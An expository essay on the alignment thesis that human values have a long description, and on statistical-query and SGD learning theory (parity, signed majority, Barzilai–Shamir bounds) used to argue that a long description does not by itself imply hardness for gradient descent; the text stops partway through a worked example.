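# Complexity of Human Value and the Difficulty of Learning It by Gradient Descent

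## The two claims, and the terms needed to state them

Complexity of value is the thesis that human values have no short specification, meaning that no brief program, formula or set of rules picks out what people care about. It comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make artificial systems act as people would want. Its best-known proponent is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The thesis concerns a goal that programmers write into a machine by hand, whereas engineers now mostly train neural networks on examples by gradient descent. Learning theory, the mathematical study of what algorithms can learn from data, describes which targets are hard to learn this way. The claim that values are hard to write down is therefore separate from the claim that they are hard to learn by gradient descent, and whether the first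 implies the second depends on what each means.

### The thesis and its three parts

In *Complexity of value*, a wiki article last updated in April 2016, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that has to do right things "without further looking at humans". It must be complete when its builders finish, and it can't rely on a large amount of later human advice to fill the gaps. He argues that such an AI's goal would need to contain a large amount of data, since a goal that fits into a small amount of data or code would not lead to acceptable results.

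Complexity of value goes beyond the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a highly capable AI could pursue almost any goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. It adds the claim that "do the right thing" takes far more code to specify than "make diamonds". If it took hardly more, orthogonality could still be true, but the job would be easy, because builders would only have to remember to put that goal in.

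The intuition that human value is complex comes from a list by William Frankena, an American moral philosopher. It contains things that many cultures and people seem to value for their own sake: life, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, a just distribution of goods, freedom, peace, adventure, a good reputation and many others. Yudkowsky argues that attempts to shorten the list by treating some entries as means to others usually fail once a strong optimiser can look for other means. Suppose people want freedom because it makes them happy. An AI that cares only about happiness might give people some more freedom while it has little power. With a lot of power, it would produce more happiness by filling the world with brains set to maximum happiness, and freedom would be lost.

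Frankena's list fits in one paragraph, so its many entries do not by themselves add up to many bits. Any great complexity would have to come from defining the terms. A program with an entry for "friendship" would need a definition that separates the valuable kind from its imitations, and Yudkowsky doubts that many of the terms have short definitions like that. He also grants that nobody can settle the question without a well-specified metaethics, meaning an account of what makes a judgement of value correct.

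He breaks the thesis into three propositions that would together imply it. *Intrinsic complexity* is the claim that value comprises a large number of independent facts which no single simple rule generates. He illustrates this with a conversation in which someone tries to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI proposes a universe of tiny learning programs receiving high rewards, then a brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, then a person in a simulated world, and each objection raises something that the earlier answers did not settle. *Incompressibility* is the claim that attempts to reduce these facts to an elegant principle fail, as Yudkowsky thinks Jeremy Bentham's reduction of all value to pleasure did, and that no simple instruction happens to produce the same outcomes in another way. *Fragility* is the claim that a slightly wrong definition, once an AI acts on it, loses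 most of the value; in his example, an AI with 950 bytes of a 1000-byte definition might achieve none of it. An older LessWrong wiki entry with the same title, *Complexity of value*, compares this to dialling a telephone number, where getting nine of ten digits right does not connect you to someone 90% similar to your friend.

Yudkowsky contrasts human values with truth-finding, which he thinks has a simple core. Much of it consists of preferring hypotheses that are simple and fit the evidence. Natural selection shaped people to find fruit and avoid snakes, and the same mental abilities later let them discover general relativity. He doesn't expect values to generalize this way, because he thinks they have no comparable core that an AI could learn from a few moral problems and apply to the next one.

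The thesis depends on the condition about not looking at humans, which is easy to forget. Yudkowsky also states the thesis as the absence of any "simple and non-meta solution". A reader commenting on Arbital's *Complexity of value*, a copy of the same article, asked what "non-meta" excluded. The author's answer included an AI that tries to learn human values from labelled data and asks about ambiguous cases. Such an AI could start from a fairly short program and take the rest from people. The thesis is therefore compatible with learning, and writers often use it to argue for learning, since it rules out writing the goal by hand.

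### Description length

Complexity here means Kolmogorov complexity, or description length. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) introduces it as the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints a given string and then halts. A run of ten thousand 1s has a very small description length, because a one-line loop prints it. The first million digits of π look patternless, but a short program prints them too. A record of ten thousand tosses of a fair coin almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. The description length of a function is likewise the length of the shortest program that computes its output for every input, to any required precision.

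The length of an object's shortest program depends on the programming language, within limits. A LISP programmer can take the shortest Java program for an object and put in front of it a compiler, written in LISP, that translates Java. The shortest LISP program is therefore longer than the shortest Java program by at most the length of the compiler, which is the same for every object. This constant becomes negligible as strings get longer, but it can matter for a single object. For example, someone could invent a language in which a single instruction means "human value". Value would then have a description of a few bits, because all the detail would be in the compiler. For this reason, Grünwald and Vitányi call the theory asymptotic and say that a bare figure for one object's complexity is not very meaningful. The claim that value has a long description is about ordinary, general-purpose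 languages, and the description has to be long compared with the compilers that translate between them.

A second limitation is that no program can compute description length in general. Finding a program for an object gives an upper bound, but failing to find a shorter one does not show whether one exists. This matters for incompressibility, because Yudkowsky admits he has no general demonstration of it and relies on counting instead. There are far fewer short programs than long strings, so most long strings cannot have a short program. Grünwald and Vitányi show that the share of *n*-bit strings with a description shorter than *n* − *k* bits is below 2<sup>−*k*</sup>, so fewer than one string in 10<sup>24</sup> can be shortened by more than ten bytes.

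But the bound applies to strings drawn at random. The digits of π are compressible because a short program can generate them. Human values came from evolution and culture, and we can't tell by counting strings whether values produced that way are compressible.

Yudkowsky raises such a case. Suppose that a very simple Turing machine, an abstract computer with perhaps 100 internal states, could re-run entire evolutionary histories, create and discard a hundred billion intelligent species, and stop at one that resembled humanity. Value would then have a very short description. He sets the case aside because the machine would need an unrealistic amount of computing power and running it would gravely wrong the minds it created. So he counts the thesis as true only if there is no reliably knowable way, by viable and acceptable methods, to specify the AI's preferences simply and still get enough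 of the possible value.

Description length counts only the bits in a program, not its running time, so a program that finishes in a second scores the same as one of equal length that would take billions of years. If the evolution machine existed, the older definition on LessWrong, which states without qualification that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, would be false, while Yudkowsky's condition could still hold. Computer scientists have defined measures that also count running time, and one of these might fit his condition better, but he states the thesis in terms of program length alone.

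The *conditional* description length of *x* given *y*, written K(*x*|*y*), is the length of the shortest program that prints *x* when it receives *y* as an extra input. It can exceed the ordinary description length by at most a constant, because a program can always ignore *y* and produce *x* from scratch (*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, 2025). It can also be much smaller. A random string of a million bits has an ordinary description length of about a million bits, but a program that receives a copy of the string needs only the instruction to print it.

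If *x* is value and *y* is everything that people have written about how to live, or a large file of their judgements on particular cases, then the number of bits needed to get *x* from *y* is a different quantity from the one in the thesis. Knowing that one is high does not determine the other. But a program for the data followed by a program that extracts value from the data is itself a program for value. So if value needs a long description and the extraction program is short, the remaining bits must come from the data. Frankena's list is a small example, because it is a usable description for a reader who already knows what friendship is.

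It is an open question whether a short extraction step exists. The summary of "Meta-rules for (narrow) value learning are still unsolved", a page filed under Arbital's article, says that nobody yet knows a simple rule for inferring humans' true values from observations of them.

### Gradient descent and correlation

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable settings, called weights, and gradient descent is the usual way to adjust them. The trainer supplies labeled examples. The network computes an output for each example, and a formula called the loss measures how far the outputs are from the labels. The training program uses calculus to find which direction to move each weight to lower the average loss over a batch of examples. It moves all the weights slightly in those directions, then repeats with another batch, often many thousands of times. It never searches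 for a short program. The labels affect the weights only through averages over examples, so if those averages are nearly the same whatever the target is, the steps carry almost no information about the target.

Correlation is the simplest average of this type. For two functions whose outputs are always +1 or −1, it is the average, over all inputs, of the product of their outputs. In a toy case, an outcome counts as good only if the people in it are happy and their beliefs about their lives are true.

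| People are happy | Their beliefs are true | Label: the outcome is good | Happy × label |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

If all four rows are equally common, the products in the last column average 2/4, so happiness has a correlation of 0.5 with the label. Correlation also equals 1 minus twice the share of inputs on which the two functions differ (O'Donnell and Tan, 2012, *Analysis of Boolean Functions*), which is a quicker way to calculate it. Here they differ on one row in four, so the result is again 1 − 2 × ¼ = 0.5. A correlation of 1 means that the functions are identical. A correlation of 0 means that one predicts the other no better than a coin flip would, as with the first two columns of the table. A correlation of −1 means that they always disagree, which is as useful to a learner as constant agreement because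 the learner can flip every answer.

The correlation between two functions depends on the distribution of inputs, and the result above assumes that every row is equally likely. In data where happy people nearly always have true beliefs and unhappy people nearly always have false ones, the first and last rows might each make up 45% of the cases and the middle two 5% each. The correlation between happiness and the label would then rise to 0.9, even though the rule for a good outcome is the same.

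### Value as a function with labels

Both claims require treating value as a function, as in the table. The input is a description of a situation or an outcome, and the output is a judgement of it, which in the simplest version is +1 for acceptable and −1 for unacceptable. This function is the *target*. Its description length is the length of the shortest program that returns all the right judgements, and learning it means matching those judgements on cases outside the training data. Treating value this way is a modelling choice, not a finding about human beings, and it leaves things out.

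The most obvious thing a single function leaves out is disagreement between people. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, observes that even a rule against harm means different things to different people, and asks whether drugs, junk food and abortion all count as harmful. A single function gives each case one answer, so somebody has to decide whose answer to use. Taking the majority verdict on each case produces a valid function, but it may not match any one person's values.

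People also disagree with themselves. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) gives the example of a drug addict who desires a drug and also desires not to desire it. It also describes an experiment in which young children could point at a tray of five treats or a tray of two, knowing that they would receive the other one. Three-year-olds frequently pointed at the tray of five. A function fitted to their choices would assign a higher value to fewer treats, which is surely not what they wanted.

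Values also change when circumstances change or when people reconsider them. American law once gave landowners control of everything above their land, to an indefinite height. After the invention of the aeroplane, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. A record of earlier verdicts on land ownership would contain the old rule but not the reasons for it, which people needed in order to revise it. Sotala directs these criticisms at utility functions, the numerical rankings of outcomes that economists use, but they apply equally to a function from descriptions to labels.

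There is no agreed definition of human values. Sotala complains that no proposal for an AI that learns human values says satisfactorily what they are. His own preliminary answer is that they are concepts formed from situations in which a person previously received rewards. Heylighen adds that most values are implicit, meaning that people rely on them without being aware of it and so cannot write them out. This is a bigger problem for writing a goal by hand than for learning a function from labels, because a person can often judge a case without being able to state the rule behind the judgement.

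A yes-or-no label also leaves out degree. According to Heylighen, most values are relative. They help people choose among acceptable options, as when a buyer weighs a more sustainable product against a safer one, and a single yes-or-no label can't record that tradeoff. A function with numerical outputs would keep more of this information but make the definitions messier. The two-valued function is a first approximation, so anything proved about it applies to human values only to the extent that the approximation is accurate.

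### The two claims side by side

"Values have a long description" means that every program that computes the target in an ordinary programming language, without access to human data, is many bits long. The claim doesn't involve a learner, examples or a distribution of inputs. A single short program that computes the target would refute it. That program could even be too slow to run, unless the claim also includes Yudkowsky's requirement that the specification be usable.

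"Values are hard for gradient methods" means that training by small steps, each guided by averages over labelled examples, does not come close to the target within a feasible number of steps and examples. Whether the claim holds depends on which cases the examples cover, on the network and its starting weights, and on how precisely the training program can estimate the averages. A successful training run would refute the claim for that setting, regardless of how many bits it takes to write down the target.

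Learning theorists can prove hardness of roughly this second kind. In *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms*, Reyzin (2020) surveys results about learners that receive only approximate averages over labelled examples. The standard hard case is parity, the function that indicates whether the number of −1s among chosen inputs is even or odd. His definitions concern whether one algorithm can learn *every* function in some class, whereas human value, as modelled above, is a single function.

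## Statistical query hardness and its link to gradient descent

To prove that gradient descent can't learn some class of functions, theorists usually analyse a simpler learner that receives only approximate averages, and count how many averages it would need. Michael Kearns introduced this kind of learner in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries* (1998). He wanted to identify learning methods that still work when some of the labels are wrong, and wasn't writing about neural networks.

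### Kearns's model

Kearns started from probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, the standard mathematical model of learning from examples, which Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984. A PAC learner receives random inputs with their correct labels and must, with high probability, produce a function that makes few mistakes on new inputs from the same source. It can use the examples in any way, such as comparing two of them or treating them as simultaneous equations. The number of examples and the running time must be polynomial, meaning they grow no faster than a fixed power of the input length *n*, such as *n*³.

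In Kearns's model, the learner submits *statistical queries* to an *oracle*, an idealised source of answers, and never receives individual examples. A query consists of a function *q*, which takes an input and its label and returns +1 or −1, and a tolerance *t*. The oracle can return any number within *t* of the true average of *q* over all inputs. In the toy case of happiness and true beliefs, a learner could query the average of happiness times the label, which is 0.5. With a tolerance of 0.1, the oracle can return anything from 0.4 to 0.6. Hardness proofs rely on the fact that the error doesn't have to be random, so the oracle can always return the least helpful answer within the tolerance.

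An efficient SQ learner makes polynomially many queries, each quick to compute, with a tolerance of at least 1 divided by some polynomial in *n*. The limit on tolerance represents a limit on data. *A General Characterization of the Statistical Query Complexity* (Feldman, 2016) notes that a learner with real examples can estimate an average to within *t* from about 1/*t*² of them. A tolerance of 0.01 therefore corresponds to roughly 10,000 examples, and a tolerance of 0.0001 to roughly 100 million.

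Averages are useful when labels are unreliable because random label errors change averages in a predictable way. Suppose each label has an independent 20% chance of being wrong. Every correlation with the label is then multiplied by 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6, so the correlation of 0.5 between happiness and the label becomes 0.3. Given the error rate, a learner can divide by 0.6 to recover 0.5. Kearns proved that a correction of this kind works for every SQ learner, so any class that an SQ learner can learn efficiently can also be learned efficiently from examples with random label noise.

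Since a label has only two values, every statistical query splits into averages that don't involve the label and correlations between the label and some function of the input. If the learner knows how the inputs are distributed, it can compute the label-free averages itself, so only the correlations give it information about the target. This is why correlation is central to the rest of the theory.

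### SQ dimension and the lower bound

In *Weakly Learning DNF and Characterizing Statistical Query Learning Using Fourier Analysis* (1994), Blum, Furst and colleagues found that a single number, the SQ dimension, controls how many statistical queries are needed to learn a class of functions. For a given distribution of inputs, the SQ dimension is the largest number *d* such that the class contains *d* functions whose pairwise correlations are all at most 1/*d* in absolute value. A class therefore has a high SQ dimension if it contains many functions that are nearly uncorrelated with one another.

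They proved that an SQ learner with tolerance *t* needs at least (*dt*² − 1)/2 queries before it can reliably output a function whose correlation with the target is at least *t*. This is a very low standard. A function with a correlation of 0.01 labels 50.5% of inputs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

The original proof is technical, but *Characterizing Statistical Query Learning* (Szörényi, 2009) gives a much shorter argument for learners that ask only about correlations. Let *f*<sub>1</sub>, …, *f*<sub>*d*</sub> be the nearly uncorrelated functions, and suppose the learner asks for the correlation between the target and some function *h* with values +1 and −1.

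1. Collect all the *f*<sub>*i*</sub> whose correlation with *h* is at least *t*. Let *a* be the number of functions in this collection and *F* their sum. The average of *h* × *F* is then at least *at*.
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of that average is at most the average of *h*² times the average of *F*². The average of *h*² is 1, because *h* is always +1 or −1.
3. The average of *F*² is the sum of the correlations between all pairs in the collection. Each function has a correlation of 1 with itself, which contributes *a*. The remaining *a*(*a* − 1) ordered pairs contribute at most 1/*d* each. The total is less than *a* + *a*²/*d*.
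4. So *a*²*t*² ≤ *a* + *a*²/*d*. When *dt*² is greater than 1, this rearranges to *a* ≤ *d*/(*dt*² − 1).
5. The same limit applies to functions whose correlation with *h* is −*t* or lower. In total, at most 2*d*/(*dt*² − 1) of the functions have a correlation with *h* of size *t* or more.

If the oracle answers 0 to every query, each answer is permissible for every candidate target except those counted in step 5, so each query eliminates at most 2*d*/(*dt*² − 1) candidates. The learner has to eliminate practically all *d* candidates, which takes about (*dt*² − 1)/2 queries. Choosing queries based on earlier answers doesn't help, because those answers are all 0.

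Geometrically, uncorrelated functions behave like perpendicular directions in a space with very many dimensions, and *h* is another direction in that space. It can align fully with one of them or slightly with many, but it can't align noticeably with most of them.

If the SQ dimension *d* is small, a learner can weakly learn the target by asking for its correlation with each of the *d* functions in turn. At least one correlation must be larger than about 1/*d*, since otherwise the target would have belonged to that set as well. High accuracy on a fixed distribution depends on a different quantity.

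### Parity

Parity has the largest SQ dimension one could expect from a class of its size. The table below compares two parities on three input bits. The first is the product of bits 1 and 2, and the second is the product of bits 2 and 3, so each parity outputs +1 when an even number of its chosen bits are −1.

| Bit 1 | Bit 2 | Bit 3 | Parity of bits 1 and 2 | Parity of bits 2 and 3 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
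| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

The last column contains four +1s and four −1s, so the correlation is 0 when all eight inputs are equally likely. Any two different parities are uncorrelated for the same reason. When you multiply them, every bit that they share appears twice and cancels, since (−1)² = 1. The product is therefore the parity of the bits that only one of them uses, which is +1 on exactly half of all inputs. There is one parity for each of the 2<sup>*n*</sup> subsets of the *n* bits, and all of them are uncorrelated with each other, so the SQ dimension is 2<sup>*n*</sup>.

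For *n* = 50, *d* is about 1.1 × 10<sup>15</sup>. With a tolerance of *t* = 0.01, each answer of 0 eliminates at most about 20,000 candidates, so the bound is about 5.6 × 10<sup>10</sup> queries, and it doubles with each extra bit. The bound disappears once *t* falls to 2<sup>−25</sup>, or about 3 × 10<sup>−8</sup>, but estimating an average that precisely takes around 1/*t*² examples, or about 10<sup>15</sup>.

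Parity makes more ordinary classes hard too. A decision tree is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions about the input. Reyzin notes that a tree with 7 nodes can compute the parity of 3 bits, and the same construction with 1,023 nodes computes the parity of 10 bits. With 1,024 input bits to choose from, trees of this size can compute about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> different parities. The SQ dimension of decision trees therefore grows faster than any fixed power of *n*, so the class is SQ-hard. The same is true of logical formulas made of an "or" of several "and" clauses, and of simple automata that read the input one bit at a time.

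### Gaussian elimination and noisy labels

Statistical queries can't find a parity efficiently, but high-school algebra can. Write each bit and each label as 0 or 1, with 1 in place of −1. Let *s*<sub>*i*</sub> be 1 if the parity uses bit *i* and 0 if it doesn't. Every example then becomes a linear equation in the unknown *s*<sub>*i*</sub>, in an arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Suppose that the inputs 101, 011 and 111 have the labels 1, 1 and 0. The equations are:

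- *s*<sub>1</sub> + *s*<sub>3</sub> = 1
- *s*<sub>2</sub> + *s*<sub>3</sub> = 1
- *s*<sub>1</sub> + *s*<sub>2</sub> + *s*<sub>3</sub> = 0

Adding the first equation to the third gives *s*<sub>2</sub> = 1. The second then gives *s*<sub>3</sub> = 0, and the first gives *s*<sub>1</sub> = 1, so the target is the parity of bits 1 and 2. This procedure is Gaussian elimination. It needs *n* independent equations, which slightly more than *n* random examples usually provide, and its running time grows roughly as *n*³. For 50 bits, a laptop would finish almost immediately. Parity is therefore efficiently PAC-learnable, even though it is not efficiently SQ-learnable.

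The method fails if the labels contain errors. If the first label in the example is changed from 1 to 0, the same steps give *s*<sub>2</sub> = 0, *s*<sub>3</sub> = 1 and *s*<sub>1</sub> = 1. The answer is now the parity of bits 1 and 3, which has a correlation of 0 with the correct parity. Elimination adds equations to each other, so one false equation makes others false. A slightly wrong set of bits also predicts the correct labels no better than a completely wrong one.

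A learner could keep drawing new batches of examples until one has no errors. With 10% of labels wrong, a batch of 50 examples has no errors about once in 200 attempts. The learner can recognise success because the right parity agrees with about 90% of new labels, while any other parity agrees with about half. This is practical for 50 bits, but for 500 bits the chance of an error-free batch is about 10<sup>−23</sup>.

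This problem, called learning parity with noise, is one of the best-known open problems in learning theory. In *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* (2000), Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman described an algorithm that runs in slightly less than exponential time. Reyzin reports a widespread belief that no efficient algorithm exists, and cryptographers have proposed encryption schemes based on variants of the problem.

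The same algorithm also shows that tolerating noise is not quite the same as learning from statistical queries. It learns parities that use only the first log *n* × log log *n* bits in polynomial time, and no SQ learner can learn these efficiently. Reyzin concedes that this class is artificial. In practice, nearly every known noise-tolerant method has an SQ version.

### Why a gradient is a statistical query

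Consider a network with output *f*(*x*) on input *x*, a label *y*, and the squared loss ½(*f*(*x*) − *y*)². The derivative of the loss with respect to a single weight *w* is (*f*(*x*) − *y*) × ∂*f*/∂*w*, where ∂*f*/∂*w* is the rate at which the output on *x* changes as the weight increases. Gradient descent moves the weight according to the average of this quantity, which is

average of *f* × ∂*f*/∂*w*, minus average of *y* × ∂*f*/∂*w*.

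The first average doesn't involve the label, so it is the same for every target. The second is the correlation between the label and the function ∂*f*/∂*w*, up to scaling. One step of gradient descent therefore amounts to one correlational query for each weight in the network.

When the target is a parity, step 5 of Szörényi's proof applies to each of these queries. For all but a tiny share of parities, the second average is too small to detect. Two copies of a network that start with the same weights and train on different parities will therefore follow almost the same path, and neither will learn its target.

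If each weight counts as one query per step, a network with a billion weights reaches the 50-bit bound of 5.6 × 10<sup>10</sup> queries in 57 steps, so the bound by itself doesn't rule out learning a 50-bit parity with a modern network. It doesn't guarantee success after 57 steps either, because the network's queries may overlap or miss the target. For 100 bits, the bound rises to about 6 × 10<sup>16</sup> steps for the same network.

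Conversely, *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) proves that gradient descent on a suitable network can do anything that an SQ learner can. The proof combines many small models, each built so that its gradient is the answer to a chosen query. In the simplest case, labels are 0 or 1, and the model outputs 1 − *w* × *q*(*x*) with *w* starting at 0. Its first output is 1 on every input, so it has a loss only where the label is 0. After one step with a step size of 1, *w* equals the average of *q* over all examples, counting those labelled 1 as zero.

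Many methods besides gradient descent have SQ versions. Reyzin's list includes support vector machines, simulated annealing, principal component analysis and most methods for convex optimisation. It also extends to evolution, since in Valiant's mathematical model of natural selection, a class of functions can evolve if and only if a learner can learn it from correlations alone. According to Feldman, in 2016 the only problem with a known algorithm dramatically faster than every SQ algorithm was solving linear equations over a finite field, as in the parity example.

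### Batch size and precision

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual batch-by-batch form of training, does not correspond exactly to statistical queries. Each batch average comes from specific examples and can reveal something about them, whereas an oracle's answer need not depend on any particular example. Reyzin notes in passing that SGD is technically not a statistical algorithm, although a version with added noise is.

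Abbe and colleagues worked out when this matters by comparing the precision of the gradient, ρ, with the batch size *b*. In their model, each entry of the gradient is between −1 and 1, and the training program rounds it to roughly the nearest multiple of ρ.

If *b*ρ² is larger than a slowly growing logarithmic factor, SGD can learn nothing that an SQ learner can't. This is because a batch average typically differs from the true average by about 1/√*b*. When ρ is much larger than this difference, rounding hides it, and an oracle with access only to the true average could have given the same answer. All the SQ lower bounds then apply to SGD, counting each weight's update at each step as one query.

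If *b*ρ is less than 1/8, SGD can simulate any PAC learner, including one that uses Gaussian elimination. The average answer to a yes-or-no query over a batch is a whole number of examples divided by *b*, so sufficiently precise gradients reveal the exact count. The network can count how many examples have the label 1, then how many of those have 1 as their first bit, and so on, with a new batch for each question, until only one example in the batch fits the description. It then reads the rest of that example bit by bit. After many repetitions, it has a complete data set stored in its weights and can run any algorithm on it.

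With 8 bits of precision (ρ = 1/256), the simulation works for batches of fewer than 32 examples. The SQ limits apply when the batch size *b* exceeds 65,536 times the logarithmic factor. Nobody knows exactly what SGD can learn between these two sizes.

Gradient descent can exceed the SQ limits even when every step uses all the training data. Abbe and colleagues prove that if ρ is less than 1/(8*m*), gradient descent on a fixed training set of *m* examples can simulate any learner that uses *m* examples. For a million examples, this takes 23 bits of precision. With precise enough arithmetic, gradient descent can therefore learn parity on some networks.

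The counterexamples, however, are very strange networks. Their starting weights must be chosen to encode the whole algorithm, and the training steps serve mainly to load data into it. Abbe and colleagues don't think modern deep learning works this way. They also mention a result by Malach and others that just requiring a network's output to be near zero at the start can greatly change what it can learn. Abbe and colleagues' theorem shows that a proof of hardness for SGD must assume something about the network, the starting weights or the precision.

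### Proofs about SGD itself

Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, take that approach, analysing ordinary SGD with one new example per step and no rounding or added noise. Their targets depend on the input only through its position along one direction (a single-index model) or a few directions (a multi-index model). To learn the target, the network's first layer has to find those directions in the *n*-dimensional input space.

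At the start, the first-layer weights point in random directions. In *n* dimensions, a random direction has an alignment of only about 1/√*n* with any particular direction, where 1 means parallel. For many targets, the true gradient is tiny while the alignment is this small, so each step consists almost entirely of noise from the single example used. The weights then follow a random walk, with no tendency to turn towards the right direction. This is hard to prove because the noise depends on both the data and the current weights. Barzilai and Shamir show that the weights still behave like a random walk if rare, very large gradients don't dominate the training.

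Their most striking result concerns the target sin(*u* · *x*), a continuous relative of parity, where *u* is an unknown vector of length √*n* and the inputs follow a normal distribution. They prove that a two-layer network's loss stays exponentially close to its starting value for the first exp(*n*<sup>1/3</sup>) steps, for any width polynomial in *n*, provided the learning rate is at most 1/*n*. This holds even if the network's units compute sines, so that a single unit with the right weights would match the target. Like parity, these functions can be learned efficiently by algorithms that don't use SGD.

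The theorem applies only above some unspecified dimension, and exp(*n*<sup>1/3</sup>) grows slowly at first. For *n* = 1,000 it is about 22,000, which any serious training run would exceed. It reaches about 10<sup>43</sup> for *n* = 1,000,000. The paper notes that any exponent below 1/2 would work in place of 1/3, and one close to 1/2 makes the barrier much higher at moderate dimensions.

Other targets are easier to learn. A target's *information exponent* is the lowest degree, starting from 1, at which a polynomial in the inputs correlates with the target once lower-degree effects are removed. When this exponent *k* is at least 2, SGD needs on the order of *n*<sup>*k*−1</sup> steps for *n* inputs, ignoring logarithmic factors. A product of four smooth, bounded functions with average zero, each depending on a different perpendicular direction, has an information exponent of 4, which suggests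 around a billion steps for 1,000 inputs. Earlier researchers had obtained such bounds for SQ learners or for modified forms of SGD, such as SGD with weights confined to a sphere.

The results also have limits. The worked cases use normally distributed inputs and a loss based on correlation. Barzilai and Shamir can prove that the gradients stay well-behaved for two-layer networks, but they have to assume it for deep ones. The contrived networks that learn parity by SGD violate this condition because the gradients of some of their units vanish during training. It is an open question whether only such networks violate it.

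The same paper also shows that SQ bounds can make SGD look worse than it is. In one example, the label is a copy of one of the *n* input bits, and the learner has to find out which one. Each wrong bit matches a random label half the time, so with a million bits, the chance that any wrong bit has matched every label after 40 examples is about one in a million. The number of examples needed grows only with log *n*, and earlier researchers had shown that SGD on a simple sparse network achieves this. But Barzilai and Shamir prove that an SQ learner with tolerance *t* needs at least *t*²*n*/2 queries, so it requires either many queries or a very small tolerance. In both cases, the equivalent number of examples grows as a power of *n*.

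The discrepancy comes from how they measure the oracle's error. Each query returns a whole vector, as a gradient does, and the oracle can move this vector up to a total distance of *t* in any direction. The most natural query multiplies the label by the input and divides by √*n* to give the vector length 1. Its true average is zero everywhere except at the correct bit, where it is 1/√*n*, or 0.001 for a million bits. An oracle with a tolerance of 0.001 can erase this signal. Real sampling noise instead spreads over all million coordinates, so the correct one soon stands out.

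Kearns's original queries return one number at a time and don't cause this problem if one counts examples correctly. The learner can ask for the label's correlation with each of the million bits at a tolerance of 0.4, and the same few hundred examples are enough to answer every query. An SQ bound on the number of queries should therefore not be read as a bound on the number of examples. Barzilai and Shamir also cite the problem of detecting a hidden pattern in noisy *n* × *n* matrices, where the estimate from SQ arguments is about *n*² samples but gradient methods need only about *n*.

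### What SQ-hardness implies for training

If a class of functions is SQ-hard and gradients are coarse relative to the batch size, no choice of architecture, starting weights or learning rate lets a network of polynomial size learn every function in the class in polynomially many steps. This theorem doesn't depend on unproved conjectures about which problems computers can solve quickly. It holds even when a small network can represent the target. For example, a small network can compute any parity if someone sets its weights by hand.

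For training with finer gradients, SQ-hardness is only a prediction. I trust it most when the bound is exponential and the network is standard. Experiments have repeatedly found that standard networks struggle with parities over many bits, and Barzilai and Shamir's result on sine functions confirms the prediction in a case where the SQ theorem doesn't apply. I trust polynomial bounds less because, in the copied-bit and matrix examples, the SQ prediction was too high by a factor that grows with *n*, which is enough to make a feasible training run look impractical.

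A low SQ dimension means that some learner can do better than chance with a manageable number of queries, and that some network can imitate this learner. It doesn't guarantee that training will succeed, because the queries made in training an engineer's actual network may be much less useful.

SQ hardness also depends on the distribution of inputs. Parity has an SQ dimension of 2<sup>*n*</sup> when all inputs are equally likely. If each bit is instead +1 with 90% probability, independently of the others, its average is 0.8. The parity of three bits then has a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 with each of those bits, compared with about 0.41 for a bit that it doesn't use. This difference is easy to detect from a gradient.

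To show that human values are SQ-hard, someone would have to specify a class of possible value functions and a distribution of situations, then show that the class contains a very large number of functions that are nearly uncorrelated over those situations. Showing that human values are complicated is not enough. Even a full proof would apply to the class as a whole, not to the one function that describes human values.

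## Why a long description and hardness for gradient methods do not imply each other

There are two families of functions on 1001 input bits in which specifying one function takes 1001 bits. A learner that sees only averages can identify any function in the first family from about 36,000 examples, but in the second it would need more queries than any computer could make. Description length therefore cannot explain the difference.

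### Signed majority and parity on 1001 bits

A *signed majority* multiplies each input by that input's assigned sign, +1 or −1, adds up the results and outputs the sign of the total. With three inputs and the signs +, − and +, the inputs (+1, +1, −1) give 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, so the output is −1. This is a crude model of weighing considerations, in which each input counts for or against and the larger side wins. The number of inputs is odd, so there are no ties.

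The other family is parity, which multiplies the bits in a chosen subset T. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says a single parity is "not complicated to describe once T is known".

A list of 1001 signs specifies a signed majority, and a list of 1001 yes-or-no entries specifies a parity, with a short fixed program to apply the list in each case. If coin tosses produce the list, a counting argument shows that the function almost certainly has no description much shorter than 1001 bits. A typical signed majority therefore satisfies two parts of Yudkowsky's thesis, because it consists of 1001 independent facts and no simple rule generates them.

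It is still easy to learn. If the other 1000 signed inputs tie, the label equals any remaining input whose sign is +1. Otherwise, one side leads by at least two, so that input can't affect the label. The correlation between the input and the label is therefore the probability of a 500–500 tie, which is approximately √(2/(π*n*)), or 0.025 for *n* = 1001. A general formula in *Searching for Regularity in Bounded Functions* (2022) gives the same value. An input with the sign −1 has a correlation of −0.025.

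To find all the signs, a learner averages input × label for each input and checks whether the result is positive or negative. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of sample averages, gives the number of examples *m* that this takes. Writing *c* for the correlation of 0.025:

1. The average for one input has the wrong sign with probability at most e<sup>−*mc*²/2</sup>.
2. The probability that any of the 1001 signs is wrong is at most 1001 × e<sup>−*mc*²/2</sup>.
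3. Setting this to 0.01 gives *m* = 2 × ln(100,100)/*c*² = 2 × 11.51/0.000636, or about 36,000.

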